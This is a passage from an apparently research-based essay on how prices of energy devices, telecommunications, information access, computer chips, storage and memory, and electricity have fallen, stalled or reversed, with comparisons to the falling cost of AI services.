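The cost of building a solar plant fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, to $667 per kilowatt of capacity. The yearly cost of upkeep fell by 55%. Plants also produced slightly more electricity for their size, partly because more of them had mounts that follow the sun. Dardour and colleagues attribute the decline up to about 2021 to accumulated experience and a change in how investors saw the risk.

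The price of modules, or finished solar panels, then fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, or some 42% a year, for a different reason. Chinese manufacturers had built far more factories than the market needed, and competition pushed their prices close to the cost of production and sometimes below it. The price of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, fell from $38.52 a kilogram in 2022 to $5.44 in 2024. In Europe, the price of high-efficiency modules fell by another 24% in 2025, to 15 cents per watt. The cheapest kind of module sold for about 7 cents per watt in early 2026, even after a small rise.

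Manufacturers absorbed part of this fall through lower profits, which they cannot do for long. While panel prices fell by two-thirds, the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by only 14%, from $50 to $43 per megawatt-hour.

In the countries that Dardour and colleagues compared, solar modules and the inverters that convert their current for the grid made up about 35% of the average cost of building a plant in 2025. The other 65% went on mounting frames, cables, labour, permits and the grid connection. Construction costs fell by about 6% that year, but the cost of solar electricity stayed flat because financing became more expensive and new plants produced slightly less for their size.

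The cost of solar electricity also depends on local conditions. In 2025, electricity from new solar plants cost $35 per megawatt-hour in India, $62 in the United States and $65 in Germany. China built so many of the new plants that it lowers the world average, which would otherwise be $55.

A megawatt-hour of solar electricity is also worth less to a buyer who needs power at night. Dardour and colleagues estimate the cost of electricity from solar plants with enough batteries to supply steady power 95% of the time. At sunny sites, that cost fell from more than $100 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to less than $85 in 2025.

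### Batteries

The price of a lithium-ion battery pack is usually quoted per kilowatt-hour of capacity, the amount of energy the pack can hold at once. According to McKerracher, head of clean transport at the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price fell from $1,474 in 2010 to $108 in 2025. This nearly 14-fold fall averages about 16% a year, a rate that halves the price every four years.

Lithium-ion battery pack prices fell 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop to too many factories and intense competition, much the same reasons Dardour and colleagues give for solar modules. Manufacturers were also switching to lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper battery chemistry. Together these factors outweighed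 rising battery metal prices. The average price in China was $84 per kilowatt-hour. BloombergNEF expected the global average to fall only 3% in 2026, to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

The price of complete storage systems for the electricity grid fell even faster than that of battery packs. Dardour and colleagues put the installed cost of a large battery that can discharge for four hours at about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, close to 30% less than a year earlier and 95% less than in 2010. The comparison with packs is loose, because BloombergNEF's average also includes batteries for cars. Still, the other parts of a system do not always slow the fall in price the way they have for solar plants.

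Battery packs are priced per kilowatt-hour of capacity, which is easy to confuse with the price per kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a pack costs $108 per kilowatt-hour and its owner charges and discharges it fully 4,000 times, storage adds 2.7 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour that comes out, before interest and losses. The owner must also buy the electricity to charge it.

### Energy sources and the devices that convert them

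Lamps, solar modules and battery packs are manufactured devices that convert or store energy. When a manufacturer finds a way to use less silver in a solar cell, every later cell can be cheaper, and the factory can ship it almost anywhere. The price of energy itself, however, also includes things that factories cannot mass-produce. Horse fodder became more expensive in Britain before 1800 as a growing population put pressure on farmland. In the mid-eighteenth century, taxes made up a third of what consumers paid for coal. An electricity bill covers fuel, spare generating capacity and the upkeep of the grid.

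| Price | What it covers | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Britain, 1900–1950 | Energy source, with power stations and grid | 4% |
| Light, Britain, 1700–2000 | Energy source, adjusted for the efficiency of lamps | 3% |
| Electricity from new solar plants, 2010–2025 | Energy source without fuel, at the plant | 14% |
| Solar modules, 2022–2024 | Device | 42% |
| Battery packs, 2010–2025 | Device | 16% |

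Fouquet's price of light combines the two kinds, because it is the price of energy multiplied by the amount of energy a lamp needs. It does not include the price of the lamp.

AI services also combine devices and energy, since a data centre buys chips and the electricity to run them. Greatly reducing the computation needed for each answer, like making lamps more efficient, can make the service much cheaper even if chips and electricity do not get cheaper. But the price of light fell slowly compared with that of AI. Of the prices in the table, only that of solar modules fell as fast as the 40% a year that Zhu estimates for AI, and it did so for two years when manufacturers sold at little or no profit.

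## The price of sending and finding information

Before 1845, posting a letter in the United States cost a labourer about half a day's wages, according to Field's *Communications*, a history of the American post, telegraph, telephone and internet. Most messages now cost the sender nothing extra. Some of the largest cost savings took decades to reach customers because one or a few companies controlled the route.

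### Telegrams and telephone calls

The average American telegram cost $1.09 in 1867 and $0.30 in 1898. Field attributes about half of the decline to general deflation, so the real price fell by only about 2% a year. Western Union had little competition for at least two decades of that period, and because its rates were high, the telegraph was used mainly by businesses.

Telephone service between America and Europe began in 1927, by radio, at $75 for three minutes. Beckert (2017), in *Telephone All Over the World With This Throwback AT&T Advert*, puts that at more than $1,000 in 2017 money. In 1964 AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, advertised a $12 overseas call as affordable. The average wage was then $2.50 an hour, so the call cost nearly five hours' pay.

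A three-minute call from New York to London cost about $245 in 1930, just over $30 in 1970 and $0.24 in 2000, in 1990 dollars, according to *Transport und Kommunikationskosten*, a fact sheet from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). The price fell by about 5% a year in the first 40 years and 15% a year in the next 30. The 2000 figure may be too low, since *Transport and Communication Costs Indexes, 1920-2025* puts the same call at $1 in 2001, which would make the decline after 1970 10% or 11% a year. In that series, the price falls to $0.05 in 2015 and to less than a cent in 2025.

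The cost of carrying an international call fell long before the price did. *International Telecommunications Services* (Noam, 1990) cites a study by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which found that a minute on a transatlantic cable cost $2.53 in 1956 and $0.04 in 1988, a fall of 12% a year before adjusting for inflation. According to the FCC, the average price of an international call from the United States fell only from $1.34 a minute in 1980 to $1.00 in 1990, or 3% a year.

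The cable was only part of the cost of a call, which also used the local networks at each end, but the profits were still large. In 1979, AT&T's overseas calls earned 36.5% on the money invested in them. In 1981, British Telecom charged $750,000 for a broadcast-quality link to New York that cost it $53,000. Telex, a service for typed messages, cost $2.58 a minute from Germany directly to the United States but $1.76 through London, so customers used the London route. The state telephone monopolies on the Continent tried to stop this, but the European authorities overruled them.

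The FCC began to allow competition in international phone service in 1976, and an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984. Between 1990 and 2002, the average price of an international call fell by 10% a year, to $0.28 a minute. Countries with less competition and less traffic benefited less. In 1998, a three-minute call to the United States cost an average of $1.60 from a rich country and $7.10 from one of the least developed (Busse, 2003, *Tariffs, Transport Costs and the WTO Doha Round*).

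According to the FCC (2015), the average American price reached 4.9 cents a minute in 2012 and rose by 8% in 2013, while the number of minutes fell by 5.5%. By then many callers had moved to internet services such as Skype, which charged nothing for calls between their own users. The FCC's figures don't include that saving.

### More calls on the same wire

AT&T opened the first telephone line across the United States in 1915. It used 2,500 tons of copper wire on 130,000 poles and carried one conversation at a time. A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70, or more than $500 in recent money, according to The Conversation's *Rise and fall of the landline*. By 1968 the same call cost $1.70, or about $12 in recent money. The real price fell by about 7% a year, mostly because engineers found ways to send more calls over each line.

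The main technique is multiplexing, which means sending several signals over one line at once. In 1918 AT&T's engineers began to put each call on a separate carrier frequency, much as radio stations share the air, and so fitted four times as many calls on a line. In the 1960s they began to send calls as digits. The equipment measures the sound of a voice 8,000 times a second and records each measurement as eight binary digits, so one call needs 64,000 digits a second. The line then takes one measurement from each of 24 calls in turn, adds a single digit to keep the two ends in step, and repeats the cycle 8,000 times a second:

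(24 × 8 + 1) × 8,000 = 1,544,000 digits per second

The system worked on the copper wire that most cities already had, so the telephone company could carry 24 calls without laying another cable.

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries pulses of light. It can carry much more data per second than copper, and several colours of light at once, each with its own stream of data. The owner can therefore raise the capacity of a fibre already laid by replacing the equipment at its ends. Noam reports that the number of transatlantic voice circuits grew from 89 in 1956 to 37,800 in 1988, the year the first fibre cable across the Atlantic opened.

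Packet switching makes better use of existing capacity. An ordinary telephone call holds a circuit open even while nobody is speaking. A packet network instead cuts a message into short labelled pieces, sends each by whichever route is free, and puts them back in order at the other end. Field mentions estimates that moving all voice calls to packets would double the network's effective capacity.

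Mobile networks share a limited range of radio frequencies. They use many low-power transmitters, each covering a small area called a cell. Cells that do not touch can use the same frequency for different calls. Competition has affected mobile prices at least as much as engineering has. India's telecom regulator put the average price of a gigabyte of mobile data at about 270 rupees in 2014 and 12 rupees in 2018, a fall of more than half per year on average. A new operator, Reliance Jio, entered the market in 2016 and gave its service away for the first few months.

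### Internet transit and the fibre glut

An internet provider pays a larger network to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Sellers of this service, called transit, charge a monthly price for each megabit per second (Mbps) of traffic. DrPeering's *A Business Case for Peering in 2010* puts the US price at $1,200 in 1998, $675 in 2000, $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010. The price fell 240-fold in 12 years, an average of 37% a year, which is close to the 40% that Zhu estimates for AI.

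The figures are rough because most contracts are confidential, and DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?* acknowledges that they have always caused "heated debate" among transit buyers. The price also depends on volume. Norton (2004), in *Current street prices for US Internet Transit*, collected quotes of about $125 per Mbps for a customer who committed to 1 Mbps and $45 for one who committed to 100. DrPeering's series runs to 2015, but its last years appear to be projections. It lists $0.63 for 2015, while ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015) gives a median price of $1.00 in London that year.

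The price of sending information fell partly because the networks collapsed in value. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre, and many of their investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. Several companies built along the same routes, and much of the fibre had no equipment connected to it.

Suppose a company has built a network that can carry 100,000 Mbps. Interest and depreciation cost $120 million a year, and running the network costs $12 million. At full capacity, the company must charge $110 per Mbps a month to cover all its costs, but only $10 to cover its running costs. It cannot recover the construction cost by removing the cable, so if a rival with spare capacity offers $50, the company does better to match that price than to lose the customer. The two can keep undercutting each other until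 the price is close to $10, and neither can then pay its debts. If a new owner buys the bankrupt network for a tenth of what it cost to build, interest and depreciation fall to $12 million a year, and the new owner makes a profit at any price above $20.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought a majority of the reorganised company for $250 million. Lenders and shareholders had paid for most of the network, and its customers continued to benefit from it. In 2004, Norton described the American market as "amazingly unhealthy and cut throat".

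The glut explains only part of the decline. By DrPeering's figures, the price fell by 44% a year from 2000 to 2003 and by 46% a year from 2005 to 2008, well after the bankruptcies. Network equipment was still improving, and buyers had come to expect lower prices. DrPeering's *Why do Internet Transit Prices Drop?* describes suppliers who tried to hold their prices, lost customers to more aggressive competitors and then lowered them.

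Transit prices are still falling, but more slowly. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) reports an average fall of 17% a year across major cities between 2023 and 2026, and of 11% to 13% in hubs such as London and New York. The lowest price on offer had stopped falling at $0.03 per Mbps, down from $0.06 in 2021, according to TeleGeography's *2021 Global IP Transit Price Trends*. Much of the remaining decline is in places that started with high prices. In Mumbai, where new cables and sellers are arriving, the price fell by 35% a year to $0.97. In Seoul it fell by only 4% a year to $0.82, which TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* attributes to government rules on how networks connect. The average price of home internet in America, however, rose by nearly 5% in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *2025 average price for internet increases due to new multi-gig offerings*.

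| Price | Period | Total fall | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US telegram* | 1867–1898 | 3.6-fold | 4% |
| Call, New York–San Francisco | 1915–1968 | About 40-fold | 7% |
| Call, New York–London | 1930–1970 | 8-fold | 5% |
| Call, New York–London | 1970–2000 | 30- to 125-fold | 10–15% |
| Internet transit, US* | 1998–2010 | 240-fold | 37% |
| Mobile data, India* | 2014–2018 | 22-fold | 54% |
| Internet transit, major cities* | 2023–2026 | 1.7-fold | 17% |

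\* Not corrected for inflation.

### Books, encyclopedias and paid searches

Finding a fact may take money, time or both, and neither amount need match what the supplier spends. A medieval scribe had to copy every book by hand, whereas a printer sets the type once and then needs only paper, ink and a little labour for each further copy. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar reports that book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, which is only about 2% a year. Printing reduced the time needed to find a fact much less, because readers still had to get hold of the right book and search through it.

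The last printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* filled 32 volumes and cost $1,395. A family that looked something up once a week for ten years paid about $2.70 per lookup, and each search took a few minutes. Most of that money went on editing, printing and selling the set, because each lookup cost the publisher nothing once the set was sold. According to Field, CD-ROMs and the web greatly reduced the market for printed encyclopedias.

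Wikipedia, which opened in 2001, is free to read, and a reader can usually find the right article in less than a minute. Serving one more page costs almost nothing, but the charity that runs the site spends well over $100 million a year, mostly on staff and only a few million on hosting. Its accounts do not include the unpaid hours of the volunteers who write the articles.

Before the web, professionals searched for articles and patents in databases such as Dialog, which opened to paying customers in 1972 and charged for connection time. At $90 an hour, a ten-minute search would have cost $15. The charge encouraged users to have a trained librarian do the search, planning it before connecting. Half an hour of planning by a librarian earning $20 an hour would have added $10.

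A web search has no charge by the minute, so people type a rough query, look at the results and try again. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, five minutes of this uses $2.50 worth of time. The total is far below the $25 of the database search, but nearly all of it is time, and making the search itself cheaper would save this user nothing.

### Who pays when the price is zero

Information was sold at low prices or given away long before the internet. By 1900 an American daily newspaper sold for one or two cents, which barely covered the cost of its paper, and advertisers paid for the rest. A century earlier, Congress had set very low postage for newspapers and recovered the money through high charges on letters, so merchants who wrote to their customers subsidized newspaper delivery. Radio and television stations charged listeners nothing and sold advertising, and the advertisers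 passed the cost on in the prices of their products. Taxpayers fund the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone may use for free.

Web search shows how far price, revenue and cost can differ. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $198 billion from search and related advertising in 2024, and Google says it handles more than five trillion searches a year. Advertisers therefore paid an average of at most 4 cents per search. Morgan Stanley estimated that a search cost Google about a fifth of a cent, Reuters reported in February 2023. Users paid nothing, and would still have paid nothing if that cost had doubled or halved.

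A free service can also start charging when its other funding runs out. Around 2000, readers could get the current contents of most major newspapers free on the web. The cost of delivering an article kept falling, but papers still had to pay reporters, and many began to charge once it became clear that online advertising would not replace the revenue they were losing in print.

### Why journal prices rose

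Scholarly journals moved online in the 1990s, and sending one more copy of an article became almost free, but subscriptions still became more expensive. The Association of Research Libraries, a group of large North American libraries, found that the average price its members paid for a journal rose by 215% between 1986 and 2003. Consumer prices rose by 68% over the same period, so the price of a journal nearly doubled in real terms.

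Printing and postage were only part of a journal's cost, and publishers also had to build websites and handle more submissions. But they did not pay for the research, and they usually did not pay scholars to write or review the articles. Publishers could raise prices mainly because a researcher who needs a particular article cannot use a different one. The researcher also rarely sees the bill, which goes to the library. If the library cancels a subscription, its own scholars lose access to work they need.

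Online access saved researchers time, because they could open an article in seconds instead of walking to the library or waiting days for a photocopy. Publishers' delivery costs also fell, but libraries paid more, so an index of subscription prices would be a very poor guide to either saving.

Transit sellers had no such protection, because one seller's megabit is much the same as another's and buyers can switch. AI services seem more like transit when several models can do the same task, but they would be more like journals if a customer needed a particular model or an employer paid for a model that its staff had chosen.

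### A web search and an AI answer

The same Reuters report from February 2023 contains two estimates of what an AI answer cost at the time. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, which would be about 2 cents. Morgan Stanley estimated that Google would spend an extra $6 billion a year if AI wrote 50-word answers to half of its 3.3 trillion searches, or less than 0.4 cents per answer. The estimates differ fivefold, probably at least partly because Hennessy and Morgan Stanley assumed answers of different lengths.

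In August 2025 Google said that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, 33 times less than a year earlier. Google had estimated in 2009 that an ordinary search used 0.3 watt-hours, so a typical Gemini answer now uses about as much electricity as a search did then. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours costs about 0.002 cents, so electricity is only a small part of the cost of an answer. Alphabet gave a broader figure in February 2026, saying that it had cut the unit cost of running Gemini by 78% during 2025. That 4.5-fold fall is larger than any one-year fall in DrPeering's transit series.

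The company chose both measures, and neither is a price. A median also gives little information about the longest and most expensive requests. At $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written, a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token question costs 0.6 cents. If the model first reads 20,000 tokens of web pages to check the facts, the cost rises to 4.6 cents. As with reasoning models, the cost of an answer can rise while the price per token falls.

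Many users pay nothing for these answers, just as with search. Subscribers and investors have covered most of the cost so far, and OpenAI began to test advertising in ChatGPT in early 2026. Users mainly gain time. If an AI answer replaces five minutes of searching, it saves the person in the earlier example time worth $2.50, many times the cost of producing the answer. Spending four minutes checking the answer would reduce that saving to 50 cents.

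## Price declines that slowed, stopped or reversed

A steady fall in price can end for several reasons. Engineers may reach a physical limit, an input may become scarce, or the product may become harder to build and license. Sellers may face too little competition to pass on their savings, or demand may grow faster than factories can expand production. It is often hard to tell at the time which of these has happened, but the cause matters to a forecaster because shortages are usually temporary and physical limits usually last.

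### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes each second. Intel's fastest chip for personal computers ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and at 1 gigahertz in 2000, a rise of about 40% a year. Its fastest chip reached 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, and Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip could reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, a rise of only 2% or 3% a year.

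Until 2004, chips had roughly followed a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. A transistor uses power at a rate of about

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), *V* is the operating voltage and *f* is the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k* and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance falls by *k*, the square of the voltage falls by *k*², and the transistor can switch *k* times as often, so its power falls by *k*². But *k*² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. With the industry's usual shrink of 30%, *k* is about 1.4. Each generation therefore had twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, for the same heat.

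Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling, and it ended in 2004, according to *Computing beyond Moore's Law*. Clock speeds stalled mainly because of the power needed at higher frequencies, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011).

The voltage had stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. The leak grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold, and making the transistor smaller doesn't reduce the leak. Slides on the National Research Council report put the lowest practical threshold at 200 to 300 millivolts. The operating voltage has to be well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly,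 so it stayed near 1 volt.

Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports significant leakage once this layer was less than seven atoms thick. From 2007, manufacturers reduced this leakage with a new hafnium-based insulator, but that did not solve the problem with the threshold.

If the voltage stays fixed, another 30% shrink with a 40% faster clock leaves each transistor's power unchanged, so twice as many transistors give off twice the heat. Even at the same clock speed, the chip's power rises by about 40%. Designers kept clock speeds roughly level and added processor cores. On Coyle and Hampton's figures, the cost of CPU computing then fell about half as fast as before.

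Engineers had long known that the threshold would be a problem, because Dennard's paper noted that this leakage would not shrink along with the transistor. But they could not know when the leakage would start to matter, or whether someone would find a way round it first.

### The dispute over the cost of a transistor

Transistors kept getting smaller after 2004, and for some years they also kept getting cheaper. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimates in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) that the cost of making a transistor historically fell by 20% to 30% a year. Whether that cost is still falling with the newest generations of chip technology is disputed.

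Estimates of wafer prices help explain why. *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC charged $2,891 for a wafer made with its 28-nanometre process, $9,346 for a 7-nanometre wafer and $16,988 for a 5-nanometre one. TSMC said that its 5-nanometre process fitted about 1.8 times as many logic transistors into the same area as its 7-nanometre process. The wafer also cost about 1.8 times as much, so the cost of a logic transistor stayed about the same. The memory cells that fill much of a modern processor shrank by only about a fifth, so they became some 40% more expensive.

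Handel Jones, head of the consultancy International Business Strategies, argued in 2014 that the cost of a logic gate had stopped falling at the 28-nanometre generation, which entered production around 2011. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented a similar finding in 2023. Intel's managers disagreed, and maintained until at least 2017 that their cost per transistor was still falling because they packed transistors tightly enough to more than offset the higher cost of wafers. But Intel's 10-nanometre chips then came out about three years late, which slowed the yearly fall in cost.

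Whether the cost per transistor is still falling also depends on when it is measured. A new process is most expensive in its first years, while the manufacturer is still recovering the cost of the equipment, so a transistor can get cheaper later without getting any smaller. Coyle and Hampton cite a price index by Byrne and colleagues (2023), based on transistor counts for many types of chip, that shows a milder slowdown in price declines from the late 2000s than the official indexes do. The cost per transistor seems close to flat for customers who move to each new generation immediately, but still falling for those who can wait.

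### Disks and memory chips

For about 30 years, the price of a gigabyte of disk storage fell by 30% to 40% a year. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* gives the long-run decline as tenfold every 4.6 years, or 39% a year. The industry named the trend Kryder's law, after the engineer Mark Kryder, and many people who ran archives treated it as permanent.

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make hard disks, and prices almost doubled. Backblaze, a storage company that buys disks by the thousand, reported in *Farming Hard Drives* that prices took about two years to return to their earlier level. In 2012, an observer could reasonably have blamed the floods for the break in the trend.

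The trend had broken earlier. In *Patting Myself On The Back* (DSHR blog, 2017), David Rosenthal, who works on digital preservation, dates the slowdown to 2010. On the old trend, four-terabyte drives should have been on sale that year, but the first ones arrived only in late 2012, as he noted on the blog at the time. By 2014 a gigabyte cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. Four years without any progress would produce about the same gap, since a fall of 40% a year would have cut the price 7.7-fold.

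The slowdown in hard drive price declines outlasted the flood damage. Backblaze paid 11.4 cents a gigabyte in 2009, 3.3 cents in 2017 and 1.4 cents in November 2022, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022). That is a fall of about 14% a year over the whole period and about 15% a year after 2017.

The cause was mainly physical. A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains, and if the grains are too small, ordinary warmth can flip them. To store data more densely, manufacturers had to develop drives that heat each spot with a laser while writing to it. On the DSHR blog in 2014, Rosenthal blamed the "fearsome cost" of that transition, together with mergers among disk makers. Backblaze counters that prices kept falling after the mergers, but concedes that nobody can say how far they would have fallen without them.

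*The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) examined what a slowdown would mean for archives, which must pay to keep data indefinitely. If storing data for a year costs $1 today and the price falls by a fraction *r* each year, the total cost of keeping it for ever is 1/*r* dollars, ignoring interest. That total is $2.50 if the price falls 40% a year, and about $7 if it falls 14%. At the slower rate, an archive that charged its depositors $2.50 in 2010 had collected little more than a third of what it would need.

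The price of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is working on, began to fall more slowly at about the same time. Bergal (2020) finds that the price per gigabyte fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, but by only 15% a year from 2010. The figures from a second dataset are 33% and 12%, although the two datasets may share sources. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to read, however small the memory cell becomes. Manufacturers have therefore had to build taller and thinner capacitors, which are harder to make with each generation.

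Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM. A new factory takes years to build, so prices swing widely around the trend. They more than doubled between mid-2016 and early 2018, then fell back when new capacity opened.

### The memory shortage of 2026

The latest swing is far larger. Geerling (2025) reported in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* that a 64-gigabyte memory kit he had bought for $209 earlier that year cost $650 in December. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) say in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, a forecast from the market research firm IDC, that the shortage began in late 2025. By August 2026 the cost of DRAM and of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, had risen by more than 300% in a year.

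Higher prices, rather than higher volumes, account for most of the growth in the DRAM market. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price of a unit had therefore risen about 4.5-fold. That increase reverses about nine years of price declines at the 15% yearly rate that Bergal found after 2010. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire goes further, saying that prices are back at their 2007 level and calling the surge a "historical anomaly", TechSpot reports.

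Demand from AI data centres is the main cause. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a kind of DRAM in which manufacturers stack several chips. Micron has said that each gigabyte of it takes about as much factory capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which could have gone into phones and laptops. High-bandwidth memory has no public market, according to Stanford's *Memory Prices* dataset, and the published prices are analysts' estimates.

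IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its memory capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Such contracts usually last three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*).

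These contracts concentrate the shortage on other buyers. Suppose factories can make 100 units and AI companies have reserved 50. If the AI companies then need ten more, the other buyers are left with 40 instead of 50, and the price has to rise until they cut their purchases by a fifth. Many large buyers have some protection. Price caps in long-term agreements cover nearly half of DRAM purchases, according to the research firm TrendForce, as reported by the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026).

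Phone makers are among those that have had to raise prices. IDC expects shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and the average smartphone price to rise by 29%, then by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. The average overstates how much the prices of individual phones have risen, because cheap models are disappearing. By IDC's figures, phones under $200 made up about 42% of shipments in 2025 and about a quarter in 2026. Suppose a shop sells five phones at $150 and five at $750, for an average of $450. If it can no longer get three of the cheap ones, the average rises by 29%, to $579, although no phone has become more expensive. In reality, makers have also raised prices, and some phones left the under-$200 group only for that reason. A matched-model index would separate price increases from the loss of cheap models, but it would not measure the harm to a buyer who can no longer find a phone for $150.

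The shortage also raises the cost of AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending will be 50% higher. On those figures, for every $100 the companies invest in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would invest $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. The forecast may be too high, but if it is roughly right, most of the extra money will go to memory rather than to more processors or buildings.

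Forecasters disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027 and persist through 2028, and Micron expects tight supply beyond 2027 (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). Both companies are asking customers to sign long contracts, which gives them a reason to predict a long shortage. IDC, which sells no memory, also expects no relief until the second half of 2028.

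TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise by 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and by smaller amounts in each quarter of 2027, ending with a rise of 0% to 5% in the final quarter, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The 2027 forecasts compound to a rise of between 8% and 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, which would still leave them several times as high as in early 2025.

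Earlier memory shortages ended when new factories opened, and this one probably will too. How fast prices would fall afterwards is less certain. Before the shortage, the price of DRAM was already falling at less than half its long-run rate, and new factories would not make its capacitors easier to shrink.

### "Too cheap to meter" and the price of electricity

On 16 September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected an end to famine, much longer lives and easy travel under the sea. He named no technology in the sentence about electricity, and most people took him to mean nuclear fission, the process in existing reactors. His son later said he had been thinking of nuclear fusion, which the Commission was then studying in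 secret.

Strauss predicted electricity too cheap to meter, which is different from free electricity. A company that meters its customers has to install the meters, read them and work out each bill. If metering costs more than the electricity, the company does better to charge every household a flat fee, as many American telephone companies did for local calls. Uranium is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, but electricity bills also pay for enough power stations and wires to meet the highest demand of the year. Customers who paid nothing for an extra kilowatt-hour would use more at the busiest times, and the company would have to build more capacity. Metering could therefore be worthwhile even if the fuel cost nothing.

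When Strauss spoke, electricity had been getting cheaper for decades. US government figures put the average household price at 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1960 and 2.2 cents in 1970. In 2024 prices, that is a fall from about 28 cents to 18 cents, or 4% a year. The real price then rose to about 21 cents in 1985. In 2024, American households paid an average of 16.5 cents, only about 7% less in real terms than in 1970.

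The historian Richard Hirsh's *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989) finds that the technology had stalled in the 1960s, before the oil crisis of 1973. The best steam stations had already reached about 40% efficiency. Hotter steam damaged boilers and turbines, and the largest new units broke down more often than smaller ones. As with disks, a sudden shock came soon after technical progress had slowed, and it drew attention away from the slowdown because it was the more obvious explanation.

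*Historical costs of coal-fired electricity and implications for the future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2011) breaks down the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a plant fell until 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of added equipment to clean the smoke, and then levelled off. The price of coal moved up and down with no long-run trend. Coal prices therefore limit how far the cost of this electricity can fall, because a plant would still need fuel even if it cost nothing to build.

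### The rising cost of nuclear reactors

Nuclear plants have cheap fuel but are very expensive to build. Analysts usually compare their overnight cost, which is the cost of construction without interest, as if the plant were built in one night.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. (This is Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, not the economist William Nordhaus.) In the United States, the cost fell steeply after the first demonstration plants of the 1950s. The cheapest large reactors, begun in the late 1960s, cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. Those begun about five years later cost two or three times as much. Many of the reactors still unfinished in March 1979, when a reactor at Three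 Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt, and a few cost far more.

Part of the early decline in price did not reflect lower costs. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen nuclear plants at fixed prices to win customers, and lost heavily on them.

France built most of its reactors in one continuous programme, with a single state-owned utility and a few standard designs, so its costs should have been the most likely to fall. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that they rose more than threefold in real terms between the first reactors and the last. He called this "negative learning". The utility had not published the cost of each reactor, so he estimated it from yearly investment totals. In 2012 the French Court of Auditors published costs for the individual reactors, which show that costs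 at most roughly doubled.

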